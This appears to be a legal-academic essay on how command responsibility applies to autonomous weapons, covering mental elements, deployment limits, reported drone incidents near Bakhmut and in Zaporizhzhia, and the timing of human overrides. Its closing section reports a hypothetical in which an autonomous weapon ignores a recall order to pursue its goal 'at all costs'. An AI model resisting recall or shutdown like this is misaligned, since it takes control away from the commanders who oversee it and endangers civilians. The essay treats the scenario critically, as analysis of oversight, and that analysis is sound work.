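Even if a weapon counted as a subordinate, its commander could be liable for failing to prevent a crime only if the weapon committed one. Most war crimes require a mental element, usually intent and knowledge. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around this requirement.

Buchan and Tsagourias think a weapon can satisfy the mental element of a crime. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a result will normally follow. They think a weapon can have both kinds of awareness, because its sensors can recognise a circumstance and its code may specify that a target will be destroyed if the weapon attacks. Crootof wrote in 2018 that artificial intelligence had not yet reached the point where a weapon could be said to act intentionally or recklessly, but that objection could cease to apply as the technology improves.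 Spadaro's objection depends less on the state of the technology, because she ties the mental element to blameworthiness, which she finds only in human beings.

In a typical malfunction, the weapon classifies a bus full of civilians as a military truck. If the weapon "knows" anything, it "knows" that it is about to destroy a military truck. Even if Buchan and Tsagourias are right about machine awareness, the weapon has made a mistake, and a human soldier who made the same mistake would lack the intent to attack civilians.

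Their preferred solution is to drop the mental element. A crime has been "committed" for the purposes of command responsibility, they argue, once its physical element is present, for example when a weapon directly targets a civilian network. Whether anyone is culpable for it is a separate question. They give several reasons:

- A commander can be liable without knowing who the perpetrators were, so a court may have no particular person whose state of mind it could examine.
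- The duty to prevent arises before the crime is complete.
- Courts have extended the doctrine to inchoate crimes, which are offences such as attempts that need not end in the intended harm.
- A commander who fails to stop a mentally impaired soldier from killing civilians is still liable, although the soldier has an excuse.
- Command responsibility punishes the commander's own dereliction of duty and does not make her a participant in someone else's crime.

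The first three reasons give the argument little support. Judges can infer from a massacre that the killers acted deliberately without learning their names. A duty to prevent crimes that are about to happen still concerns crimes, and a person who attempts murder has a guilty mind.

The impaired soldier is a harder case for Spadaro. She replies that an excuse is an exception for a person who would ordinarily be answerable, whereas a machine can never form the mental element. One could add that an excused soldier may still have intent. A soldier with a serious mental illness may fully intend to kill the people in front of him and yet not be to blame for it, but a malfunctioning weapon has no such intention.

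The argument from dereliction has support in the case law. In Halilović, the ICTY trial judges held that a commander is responsible for his own omission and not as though he had committed the crime himself. But they also wrote that he bears this responsibility "because of the crimes committed by his subordinates", so his liability still depends on those crimes. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible "for" their forces' crimes, and Spadaro cites a commentary according to which most scholars and judges accept that view. The argument would therefore be harder to win at the ICC than it might have been at the ICTY.

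The definition of war crimes raises a further problem. Many attacks that kill civilians are lawful because the attacker aimed at a military objective and did not expect excessive harm to civilians. The war crime of attacking civilians consists of *intentionally* directing an attack against them. If a court ignores intent, it may be unable to distinguish the physical element of this crime from an accident. Spadaro has the stronger argument on this point, at least under current law.

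### "Digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, revive the analogy in a different form. They focus mainly on decision-support systems, especially Lavender and Gospel, which journalists have reported Israel using to select targets in Gaza. Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as possible militants, with an error rate of around ten per cent. According to the same reporting, analysts often spent only about twenty seconds on each name and mostly checked whether the person was male. Scharf and Bazzy fear that such human approval is a formality that everyone can use to avoid responsibility.

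One proposal is that courts treat autonomous systems as "digital subordinates". A commander has traditionally had to train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders afterwards. Training a digital subordinate would mean designing it to comply with the law, testing whether it does and updating it when errors appear. Intervening would mean monitoring it and being ready to halt it. Commanders would also have to seek out information about the system and question its recommendations, as they should with a human staff officer's reports.

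Discipline is the exception because, as Scharf and Bazzy accept, nobody can discipline software. They instead apply this duty to the people behind it. Investigators would use the system's records to reconstruct what happened and find a blameworthy person. This avoids the strained reading of "repress", but if the person to be disciplined is the analyst who approved the target, then the analyst is the subordinate that the law has always required. Calling the software a "digital subordinate" may usefully remind commanders to check it, but the label does not make them liable.

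The proposal also transfers poorly to autonomous weapons. Scharf and Bazzy justify moving discipline to humans partly by arguing that decision-support systems do not make decisions autonomously. But an autonomous weapon selects and attacks its target without a further human decision, and there may be no analyst who approved that target. The proposal is therefore most plausible where a human subordinate is already available.

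### Where the human operator's innocence blocks the case

Both sides agree that a commander can be liable for failing to prevent a war crime that a human operator commits with an autonomous weapon. Spadaro extends this liability to the superiors of developers and programmers, if a prosecutor can attribute the crime to the developer or programmer and prove, among other things, a causal link and a connection with the armed conflict. This approach requires a guilty human subordinate, so it doesn't depend on whether a weapon can count as a subordinate.

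In the earlier example, the operator deliberately drew the search area over a road that refugees were using. Suppose instead that he drew it over a road that, according to good intelligence, carried only military traffic. The weapon mistakes the refugees' trucks for army trucks and destroys two of them. The operator did not intend to attack civilians and did not know he was doing so. He has committed no war crime under the Rome Statute's usual standard, so under Spadaro's reading his commander has no underlying crime to answer for. This holds even if she was not paying attention and could have prevented the deaths with a working abort function in front of her, because the doctrine requires the material ability to prevent a crime.

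If the commander and operator then learn what is happening and let the weapon continue, a prosecutor could argue that the operator commits a crime by allowing the attack to go on, because he now knows who is in the remaining trucks. Whether such an omission is enough for a crime is a separate legal question, but the commander's ability to stop the weapon could then matter to her liability.

The mental standard determines how often the operator's innocence will block a case. The ICC's appeals judges have interpreted the Rome Statute's default rule as requiring virtual certainty that the result will follow. Under Additional Protocol I, certain grave breaches need only be "wilful", which includes recklessness according to the ICRC's commentary. An operator who launches a weapon knowing that it sometimes confuses civilian and military trucks is probably not virtually certain that it will do so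 this time, but he may well be reckless. A court that accepts recklessness could therefore find an underlying crime where the ICC would not.

A previous malfunction only partly solves the problem. Spadaro argues that a first failure puts both operator and commander on notice, and that the commander may then have to stand the weapon down until someone has fixed it. However, she still requires the operator to commit the later crime with the necessary mental state. One mistaken strike makes another more foreseeable, but not virtually certain.

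Scharf and Bazzy describe the operator's position as a possible mistake of fact, because he intended to strike the target he was given but relied on faulty information about what it was. This makes the situation look less peculiar to machines, since soldiers have also attacked the wrong building because of a bad map or a false report. Kevin Jon Heller, a specialist in international criminal law, considers the accountability gap exaggerated. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, explains that his objection rests on comparing machine mistakes with human ones. The comparison is partly fair, because a commander also has no crime to answer for when a human subordinate makes an honest mistake. But autonomous weapons could make the problem larger, because fewer people will know enough to be guilty if no person looks at each target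 before the strike.

### Proposals to change the doctrine

Some writers would change the law to cover autonomous weapons. Crootof reports that Christof Heyns, then a United Nations special rapporteur, suggested in 2013 that the rules on command responsibility might need amendment. Spadaro lists a 2017 proposal by Margulies among those that would extend the doctrine to autonomous weapons themselves. States could amend the Rome Statute, conclude a new treaty, or change their military manuals and penal codes until a new customary rule emerged. Supporters of such a change need not show that existing law already treats a weapon as a subordinate, so most of Spadaro's textual objections do not apply to their proposals. She also doubts that the change is necessary or useful.

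Her reason is Crootof's fairness objection. Commanders cannot completely control people who make their own choices, so the existing doctrine requires them to punish the crimes they could not prevent. Crootof thinks it unjust to make commanders criminally liable for a weapon's actions that they can neither predict nor punish. Doing so would introduce a criminal negligence standard, contrary to the principle of no punishment without guilt. She would make states pay for the harm instead.

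Article 28 already sets a standard close to negligence, since a military commander is liable if she "should have known" of the crimes. Scharf and Bazzy want courts to use this standard for artificial intelligence. But in an ordinary case, the commander's negligence accompanies a subordinate's deliberate crime. If a malfunction causes the harm, her negligence may be the only fault, and a conviction for a war crime would misdescribe it.

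Crootof's objection is strongest when a weapon fails because of a hidden defect that careful testing did not find, and weaker when the commander knew that the weapon was unpredictable. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using weapons but does not require the weapons to have intentions. If nobody can reliably understand a system in a given setting, it should not be used there. Buchan and Tsagourias similarly write that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon where she cannot reliably predict its behaviour. A commander who does so anyway cannot fairly complain that she could not predict the particular accident. She is to blame for the launch, although it does not follow that international law already makes her criminally liable for it.

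Kraska (2021) prefers a wider idea of "command accountability". As Spadaro summarises it, this reflects how armed forces work and includes administrative and non-judicial measures as well as criminal responsibility. An army can reprimand an officer or remove her from command for careless use of a weapon without proving that an operator committed a war crime. This would cover an inattentive commander whose operator was innocent. But her own armed forces would decide whether to act, and they may prefer not to publicise the failure.

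### What remains of the test

If Spadaro is right, material ability depends on what a commander could have done about the people who operate, program and maintain a weapon, not on how well she controls the weapon itself. She could have made sure that operators knew how the system worked, how it might malfunction and how to deactivate it. She could also have given orders about the level of automation and where and when to use the weapon, demanded reports after each attack, and had technicians correct any faults these revealed. These supervisory duties resemble the measures that courts have expected of commanders in cases about ordinary troops.

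Miller (2021), in *Command Responsibility*, also finds that the doctrine can be used to define "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, as well as to convict commanders. Diplomats often use that phrase, but states have not agreed on what it requires. The doctrine can at least provide a list of what a responsible superior should be able to do.

Spadaro separates these duties from the precautions that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires of those who plan or decide upon an attack. The two overlap in practice, since choosing a different weapon or calling off a strike might satisfy both. But a commander who fails to supervise can be criminally liable for a subordinate's crime, while a failure to take precautions is not in itself an international crime, though it can make the state responsible.

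The weapon's engineering also matters on this view, because it limits what an obedient subordinate can achieve. But a commander who knows of such a limit still has power over the person about to launch the weapon.

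## Refusing or limiting deployment

Keeping a weapon on the ground requires no radio link or abort function, so this measure is less likely than an override to fail for technical reasons. It also has precedents in the law on human troops. The Bemba trial judges listed measures that a commander may have to take, including postponing an operation, excluding or redeploying violent subordinates, and conducting operations in a way that makes particular crimes less likely. Buchan and Tsagourias apply this list to autonomous weapons. The legal questions are harder, because a commander must decide whether to refuse a launch before any crime occurs, often with little information, and a court will judge her decision knowing what the weapon did.

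### Withholding, replacing and confining the weapon

A commander who withholds an autonomous weapon prevents her operators from committing any crime with it, but an operator who wants to kill refugees, for example, can use a mortar instead. Withholding the weapon can also increase unintended civilian deaths, since unguided rockets fired at a column of army trucks may kill more bystanders than an autonomous weapon that targets trucks. A court has to know what the unit would have used instead before it can decide whether refusal would have prevented the harm.

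More often, a commander will use the weapon but limit its use. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* gives three examples: a defined area, a limited period and specific categories of military objective. It argues that these limits can matter more than a last-minute intervention, because an operator watching the weapon may be overloaded, inattentive or too slow. It also concedes that commanders rarely know exactly how a system will perform, and that no testing can anticipate everything an adaptable enemy will do.

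The limits depend on different equipment, so some are more reliable than others. A time limit needs only a clock, or a battery that runs out. An area limit works only if the weapon can determine its position, and an enemy can jam satellite navigation. A limit by target type depends on the recognition software, which is often the part a cautious commander trusts least. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 per cent confidence. The figure measures how well the image fits the model, and in fog, or in front of a cardboard decoy, it may be a poor guide to what is really there. A commander who fears that the weapon will mistake refugees' trucks for army trucks would therefore do better to keep it away from roads that refugees use than to narrow its list of targets.

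A commander can also use her power to refuse deployment after a malfunction, by standing the weapon down before the next launch. She can do this only if someone reports the malfunction to her, which may not happen if the weapon destroys itself and nobody watches it strike. She may also have to ground more than one weapon. If the fault lies in software that a whole batch shares, grounding only the drone that failed won't prevent the others from malfunctioning in the same way.

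### Writing the limits down in advance

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes setting limits in a formal document she calls an advance control directive. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients sign advance care directives to record which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide. A commander would likewise decide beforehand what a weapon may do while nobody can reach it.

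Devitt's reason is that people and autonomous systems often work at different speeds. Some act faster than anyone can follow. Others do almost nothing for weeks, and the people watching them stop paying attention. A swarm does many things at once. Devitt would have commanders rehearse with these systems in simulation, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones until a person can think through each decision. Lawyers, engineers and people with operational experience would take part. The resulting directive would describe the weapon and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it suits, and the missions it may carry out. It would also record the commander's goals and tolerance of risk, separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's, and specify what the weapon must log for later review.

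Such a directive would give a court useful evidence of who had the power to set which limits. The ICC's appeals judges in Bemba wanted prosecutors to name specific measures, and a directive would show which ones the commander had considered and rejected. It could also help the defence by showing that she took care. Devitt suggests that higher commanders should understand the directive for each system under them and accept ultimate responsibility for the system's deployment. A general's signature cannot by itself create criminal liability, but it could help prove what the general knew.

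Devitt has doubts about planning ahead. She reports that in medicine, advance care directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few people can foresee the choices that will arise. War is at least as unpredictable. She takes some comfort in an autonomous system's inability to change its mind or deviate from the actions people have authorised. This seems too optimistic, because a weapon that mistakes a bus for an army truck may be following its instructions exactly while doing something its commander never meant to authorise.

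Devitt also draws on the medical idea of informed consent. She does not think a commander is morally responsible for a plan if someone withheld relevant information to get the commander's signature. Under Article 28, a court would probably also ask whether the commander should have noticed that information was missing.

### Commanders who cannot refuse

A commander may not have the power to refuse a launch. In the Australian system, as Devitt describes it, the government and the military choose the weapons and set their parameters before deployment, and the government must approve the deployment. Targeting permissions and rules of engagement come later. A company commander at the end of this process may still choose the hour of the launch and the area to search, but she has no say in whether her brigade has such weapons. The test of actual power has to match this division of authority, because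 a minister who approved the deployment may have had no control over the search area a captain chose.

If a colonel orders a captain to launch a weapon at refugees, the captain can refuse. Her refusal matters even if the colonel then finds another unit to do it, because command responsibility concerns crimes by her own subordinates, and she has kept them out of this one. If she passes the order on, she may be liable for ordering the crime herself. If the colonel bypasses her and her operator obeys him, she loses the power to prevent the crime, but she may still be able to take other measures. Those that Buchan and Tsagourias take from the Bemba trial include protesting against criminal conduct and insisting that a higher authority act at once.

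A commander who has no other weapon can still refuse to deploy an autonomous one, but refusing is more dangerous. If an autonomous gun is all that defends a base under attack, a court might well excuse the base's commander for running some risk of a mistaken strike, but it would hardly excuse her for letting an operator use the gun on people he knows to be civilians.

A commander may take over after a weapon has already been deployed. She may start a night watch with several weapons in the air, or inherit a command whose previous holder left a logic bomb, malicious code set to activate months later, in an enemy network. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a new commander who learns of such code, and knows that it will cause a crime, must take reasonable steps to prevent its activation. She could not have refused the deployment, so her duty depends on whether she can still prevent the harm.

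### Precautions in attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places a separate duty on those who plan or decide upon an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must choose weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They may not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. They must also warn civilians of attacks that may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit.

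The commander must take these precautions before every attack. If she approves a search area without finding out who uses the road, she may breach Article 57 and make her state responsible, even if no one under her command has committed or planned a crime.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) imagines a base near the front line with an automatic defence system. The system identifies people as threats if they carry weapons inside the perimeter and show signs of hostile intent, such as ignoring warnings. One night, villagers carrying machetes for protection run towards the base to escape an armed group and do not respond to lights and loudspeakers. In one version, sentries confirm the threat by sight and the commander authorises fire. In the other, the system fires without further confirmation.

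Pacholska points out that a commander can take every feasible precaution and still attack civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake. Lawyers disagree about whether such a mistake violates the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish between civilians and military targets. She finds modest support in case law and state practice for the view that it does not. In most real cases the question hardly arises, because investigators find that someone failed to take precautions. She cites the 2015 American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, which is commonly considered a violation of both distinction and the duty to take precautions.

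In her second version, the commander's real choices came earlier, when he could have required a sentry's confirmation before every engagement or drawn the perimeter so that it did not cross the villagers' likely escape route. Whether Article 57 required either step depends on what was feasible and what he knew about the area.

If nobody can recall a weapon after launch, a commander can do little to fulfil the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. The target verification done before launch must therefore remain valid for the whole flight. A road that carried only army traffic at six o'clock may be full of refugees by eight, so the commander may need to shorten the search or give the weapon a smaller area. A prosecutor could use her failure to do so as evidence that she acted unreasonably, but if her operator was innocent, that failure would not supply the underlying crime needed to hold her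 liable as a commander.

### When launch is the last moment of control

Suppose the weapon in the earlier example has no radio link and searches for forty minutes. Ten minutes before launch, the commander learns that the operator has deliberately drawn the weapon's search area over a road refugees are using, but she does nothing. When the weapon strikes, neither she nor the operator is able to stop it.

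The argument for holding the commander liable is that she could have prevented the launch by telling the operator to stop. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies when forces are "about to commit" crimes, and Buchan and Tsagourias observe that the duty to prevent begins before a crime and continues until its commission. The operator's criminal act is launching the weapon. Under the Statute, intentionally attacking civilians is a crime even if no one dies, and if a court thought the crime incomplete until the weapon struck, the launch would still be an attempt.

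Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, also stresses decisions before launch, arguing that once an enemy has jammed a drone, only what people put into it beforehand matters for liability. Castellanos-Jankiewicz sees this as a gap in the law, because a commander who launches a weapon that then kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching is unlikely to be prosecuted. The argument is persuasive about unforeseeable deaths, but the commander in the example knew before the launch exactly whom the weapon would find.

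The objection is that courts require effective control at the time of the crime. Buchan and Tsagourias quote a 2009 decision in the Bemba case that requires a commander to have such control "at least when the crimes were about to be committed". The ICTY had likewise required command at the time of the crime. If the crime occurs when the weapon strikes, control forty minutes earlier may seem insufficient.

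The wording helps the prosecution more than the defence, however, because a crime is "about to be committed" when the operator is preparing to launch. The judges also developed the timing rule to decide whether a new commander is liable for crimes that troops committed before he arrived, and they held that he is not. The commander in the example, by contrast, was in charge throughout. If her subordinate is the operator, she had effective control over him before, during and after the flight, and the missing radio link did not change that.

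The objection is much stronger if the weapon itself is treated as the subordinate, because the commander then had no control over it from the moment it took off. Buchan and Tsagourias insist that the duty to control a weapon continues after its release. They also distinguish effective control from ad hoc control over a single event. On their theory, a commander who can only decide whether to release the weapon may not have enough power over it to be its superior.

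An air traffic officer may be able to stop any drone launch by closing the airspace, but this does not make him the drone operator's superior, because he can block the launch but has no general power to direct or punish the operator. The power to refuse a launch is therefore enough only for someone who already has effective control over the person launching.

A commander's liability is harder to settle when the harm comes long after deployment. A soldier might leave a logic bomb in a hospital's network that activates a year later, after his commander has retired. She had control when he installed it, and if she knew what it would do, the delay seems a poor reason to protect her. But a court might date the crime to the day the hospital's equipment fails and hold that she was no longer his superior. It could avoid this result by dating the crime to the installation or by treating the installation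 as an attempt.

### A commander who creates her own inability

The prior-fault reply is that a commander should not escape liability by making herself unable to act. Criminal law has similar rules. Under Article 31 of the Rome Statute, a person too intoxicated to control his conduct may have a defence, unless he became intoxicated voluntarily and knew, or disregarded the risk, that he was likely to commit a crime as a result.

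Article 28 has no rule that treats commanders as able to prevent harm when they caused their own inability to prevent it, and no court appears to have added one for weapons that nobody can recall. Newton and Kuhlman's proposal that commanders assume the risk of fielding an undisciplined force is similar, but courts have not adopted it. Buchan and Tsagourias write that a reasonable commander would not deploy a weapon where she has no control over it, but they are discussing what she should have known, so their remark does not establish such a rule.

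If a commander gave up the power to prevent harm, the sounder way for a court to apply prior fault is to ask whether all the elements of liability existed while she still had a choice. This needs no new doctrine, but it will not make every careless commander liable. Treating a commander as if she still had the power she gave up would conflict with the requirement of actual power, which has been central to the test since Čelebići.

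Imagine that in March the commander orders technicians to remove the antennas from her unit's drones, because the enemy has been using their signals to find the crews. In June an operator launches one of these drones at refugees. She learns of the attack eight minutes later but cannot stop it. She could have kept the antennas in March, but nobody was about to commit a crime then, so the elements of liability never exist at the same time. She also had a good reason for removing the antennas.

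If she had learned of the operator's plan before the launch, a prosecutor would not need to prove prior fault, since she could have refused the launch. Prior fault matters only when she gives up a power early and learns of the crime too late. Even then, if the operator had already tried to attack civilians in February, a prosecutor could argue instead that she should have known he would do it again, and that she should have removed him or denied him a weapon she could not stop. If she removed the antennas so that she could later claim she was powerless, that would be strong evidence of what she expected.

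The same reasoning applies to disabling an override. Switching it off after a warning is an ordinary failure to prevent the crime, but doing so months earlier raises the same problem as the missing antennas. Skipping a test is different because it leaves the commander ignorant instead of powerless. The prosecution would have to show that she should have known of the subordinate's crime, and a test of the weapon may reveal nothing about what its operator intends.

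### The objection that refusal is nearly always possible

If the power to refuse a launch is enough to establish material ability, a defendant can almost never argue that she lacked it, because every weapon that killed someone first had to be launched. Critics could fairly object that the test would then exclude nobody and would make commanders strictly liable (liable without fault) for whatever their weapons did.

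The premise is slightly too strong, since some commanders have no say in a deployment, but it is true often enough to make the objection serious. The same objection applies to human troops, because a general can nearly always keep them in barracks. The ICC's appeals judges acquitted Bemba without denying that he could have withdrawn his troops. Withdrawal would certainly have prevented the crimes, but his power to order it did not settle whether he had to.

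The requirement that measures be reasonable can often limit commanders' liability where material ability no longer does. Suppose a brigade launches 200 autonomous weapons in a month, and one operator deliberately sends his at refugees. Refusing every launch would have prevented the crime, but it would also have prevented 199 lawful attacks and perhaps lost a defensive position. Having a second officer check each search area would have delayed each launch by a few minutes. Under the Bemba appeal, a prosecutor will probably lose if the only allegation is that the commander should have refused to use the weapons. The case is much stronger if the allegation is that she should have ordered the second check, particularly if other brigades did so.

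The knowledge requirement narrows liability further. A commander may know that any weapon can miss, or that any large unit may include a criminal, but this does not mean she knows or should know that a subordinate is about to commit a crime. In the example, she is probably not liable if the operator had given no sign of what he would do. If his previous two search areas had also covered roads full of refugees, she had reason to examine the third.

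Together these requirements answer the objection that commanders would face strict liability, provided that courts apply them strictly. Otherwise, judges may infer from a weapon's occasional mistakes that its commander should have known of a crime, and therefore that she should have refused the launch. A commander could then be convicted because her weapon was imperfect, even if she had used it carefully. The requirement that a subordinate committed a crime also guards against this, at least in courts that reject the idea that a weapon can be a subordinate.

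When material ability is easy to prove, the outcome depends mainly on what judges think a reasonable commander would have done. Armies have little experience with autonomous weapons from which to form a standard, so commanders will find it harder to predict what the law expects of them than if the test depended on a physical fact such as a broken link.

### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone manufacturer Aero Center, described to *New Scientist* a single field test that may have been the first time fully autonomous drones killed soldiers. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target within a set area. Crews later inspected the site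 with piloted drones and saw "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz puts the number of attacking drones at ten and quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Toggweiler, in *Ukraine*, adds that the drones destroyed a truck and attributes the attack to a Ukrainian unit.

The evidence is thin because the account comes from the man who supplied the technology, and he inferred the cause of death from what the piloted drones found afterwards, on a front line where soldiers die from many causes. The date is also uncertain. Сизов (2026), in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищів український ШІ безпілотник*, places the test about two years before the article was published, near Bakhmut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but the main Ukrainian counteroffensive there took place in 2023, three years before publication.

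On the facts as reported, there was no crime for which a commander could be liable. Enemy soldiers are lawful targets, and nobody has reported civilian victims. But the only known limit on the attack was its area, which is enough only if everyone inside is a lawful target. That limit would not have protected a medic, a soldier too badly wounded to fight, or one trying to surrender. A commander who knew such people were there would have had a strong reason to refuse the launch.

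According to Сизов, the drones lost contact with their operator when they entered the area. If so, the people who could have prevented an unlawful killing were those who chose the area, approved the test and launched the drones. None of the accounts identifies them. It is unclear whether soldiers or company staff controlled the launch, whether an officer could have vetoed it, or whether anyone checked the area for civilians and wounded men beforehand. If company staff launched the drones, a prosecutor would also have to prove that a military commander had effective control over those staff.

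Kokhanovskyy described the test as a one-off, and InternetUA cites a Ukrainian commander who said his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. However, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that Ukraine's former defence minister said the armed forces are testing systems in Crimea that choose targets independently.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The second incident involved civilians. On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at or near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Шподарева, 2026) reported an official toll that evening of two dead and nine injured. A third person died later. The dead were a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

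Seven weeks later *The New York Times* published findings by Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators that the drone had chosen its final target without human help. According to Meduza's summary, the drone was one of about six flying together, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. A small Nvidia computer inside held images of the terrain, which could keep the drone on course, and code showing what kinds of target it would attack. The investigators believe someone programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and look for something like a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to steer around a nearby building and exploded before it got that far.

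This is much better evidence than there is for Bakhmut, since investigators examined hardware and code, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own. But it still comes from one side in the war. The wreckage that the newspaper's reporters saw and photographed came from two other drones used in the attacks, and Meduza notes that the article does not mention the drone that killed the three people. Accounts also differ slightly on where that drone exploded. The head of the regional administration said that day that it had hit the station grounds.

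Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators had selected a category of target and not a victim. The choice of the petrol station might matter more to a criminal court. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and intentionally directing an attack at a civilian object is a war crime in a war between states, even if software picks the propane tank as the point of impact. If the person who programmed the route knew that the station was civilian, there may be an underlying crime that does not depend on the software's choice. If Russian forces had good reason to think that the station was supplying the Ukrainian army, it might have been a lawful target. The case would then depend on the expected harm to civilians and the precautions taken. It is not clear from the published accounts what the attackers knew.

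The drone had no antenna, so nobody could have called it back, and any power to prevent the deaths ended at launch. Before then, someone chose to attack a petrol station in a city in the morning, and someone decided to use a drone without a radio link. Keeping the drone out of the city would have protected the victims. Limiting its targets to propane tanks did not, because it crashed before it reached any.

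Whether one officer made all these choices is unknown, and none of the accounts names the unit, the operators or their commander. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and the attacks came in waves, which suggests planning above the level of a single crew. If a local commander was free to pick the target, he plainly had the power to refuse. If he received the drones with the route already loaded and an order to launch, he might still have been able to stop his own crew, but a prosecutor would need to know what he could see of the programmed route and whether the crew answered to him or to the people running the tests.

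Three days later, a Russian drone again struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, killing one person and injuring three, according to УНН's *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі*. It is not known whether the drone was of the same kind or came from the same unit. If both were true, the commander had another opportunity to keep the drones on the ground, and a prosecutor would want to know what he had learned about the first strike by then.

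## Ordering a human override

A commander who learns of a crime only after launch can prevent it only by stopping the weapon. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, lists deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms among the limits on the weapon itself, and treats the user's ability to supervise and intervene as a different type of control. An override needs both, since a deactivation mechanism is useless if nobody is supervising the weapon. For weapons that can be recalled after launch, whether an override could have worked depends largely on how much time the commander had.

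### The time condition

An override takes six steps. Someone notices that the attack may be going wrong, and data about it arrives. A person understands the data and decides to stop the attack. The order passes to whoever holds the controls, and the weapon obeys. The override can succeed only if

*noticing + receiving + understanding + deciding + ordering + obeying < time left before impact*

where the clock starts when the error first becomes visible. Suppose that a munition flying at 40 metres per second turns towards a bus 800 metres away, which leaves 20 seconds. The figures for each step are invented.

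| Step | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The operator sees the munition change course | 4 |
| Receiving | The link delivers a usable picture to the commander | 1.5 |
| Understanding and deciding | The commander works out what it shows and decides to abort | 8 |
| Ordering | The order goes down the chain to the operator | 5 |
| Obeying | The munition executes the command | 1 |
| Total | | 19.5 |

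The override succeeds with half a second to spare, when the munition is 20 metres from the bus. The real margin is smaller, because the munition needs some distance to turn away. At 100 metres per second only 8 seconds remain, and the munition hits the bus before the commander decides. Witnesses told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not secure control when artificial intelligence shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Some proposals for new rules would therefore set a minimum time for human decisions.

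The commander can do little about the speed of the munition or the link, but she can let the operator abort without asking. This removes the 5 seconds for passing the order and cuts the total to 14.5 seconds. Delegating that authority is therefore itself a preventive measure, and an easy one. It does not allow a timely abort in every case, because at 100 metres per second the operator would have to see the error when the munition was still more than 1,450 metres from the bus.

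Delegation also depends on the operator's good faith. His abort button gives no protection if he aimed at the bus deliberately, or if he recognises it and lets the munition fly on. His commander is also most likely to be liable in these cases, so someone else needs a button too, such as a second crew member who sees the same picture and may abort without asking the operator.

The steps take longer on some days than on others, so the total of 19.5 seconds is better understood as an average. If the totals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the crew will beat the 20-second deadline only about 55 per cent of the time, or about 92 per cent with the abort delegated. *SecODD* (2026), a paper on automated defence against cyber-attacks, defines human oversight this way, as the probability that a qualified person overrides the system within the time allowed. It proposes estimating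 the probability from logs of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, records of whether the override channel was available, and confirmation that someone was on call. Armed forces could keep similar records for weapons.

A court could not decide a commander's liability from such a probability alone. A 55 per cent chance of saving the people on the bus is a good reason to send the abort command, since trying it has almost no downside. But a commander who relied on that chance when she could have kept the munition away from the road would have a weaker defence than one who had no other option.

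### Getting the weapon to obey

The example allows one second for the munition to respond, but the actual delay depends on how the command reaches its controls. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured delays in a system that uses language models to control humanoid robots. The median delay per operator command was 4.4 seconds with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 5.9 seconds with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one in twenty commands to GPT-4o-mini took 13 seconds or longer. A small model on a local computer took about 1.3 seconds. The robots were not weapons, and the models are old. But if the munition took 4.4 seconds to respond instead of one, the total would rise to 22.9 seconds and the override would fail even at the lower speed.

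The remedy is to keep the stop function out of the slow software. In the flight tests described in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026), a language model commanded real drones through a server that checked each command. The checks took a median of 0.12 milliseconds, but they could only refuse new commands, not stop a drone already in motion. To stop a moving drone, a safety pilot held a radio kill switch that acted directly on the autopilot, bypassing both the model and the server. The paper concludes that any use outside an experiment needs a stop function with a verified limit on its response time. A prosecutor who hears that a weapon could "reject unsafe commands in under a millisecond" should still ask how long the weapon took to stop.

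*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) raises the more radical possibility that a weapon receives the order and does not follow it. In its scenario, commanders try to recall a unit after a situation has calmed down, but the system treats the recall as contrary to its goal of defending "at all costs" and keeps operating. Because the paper offers no test data on weapons, its argument about what could go wrong is a poor basis for presuming that it did. A kill switch that bypasses the targeting software would remove much of the danger.

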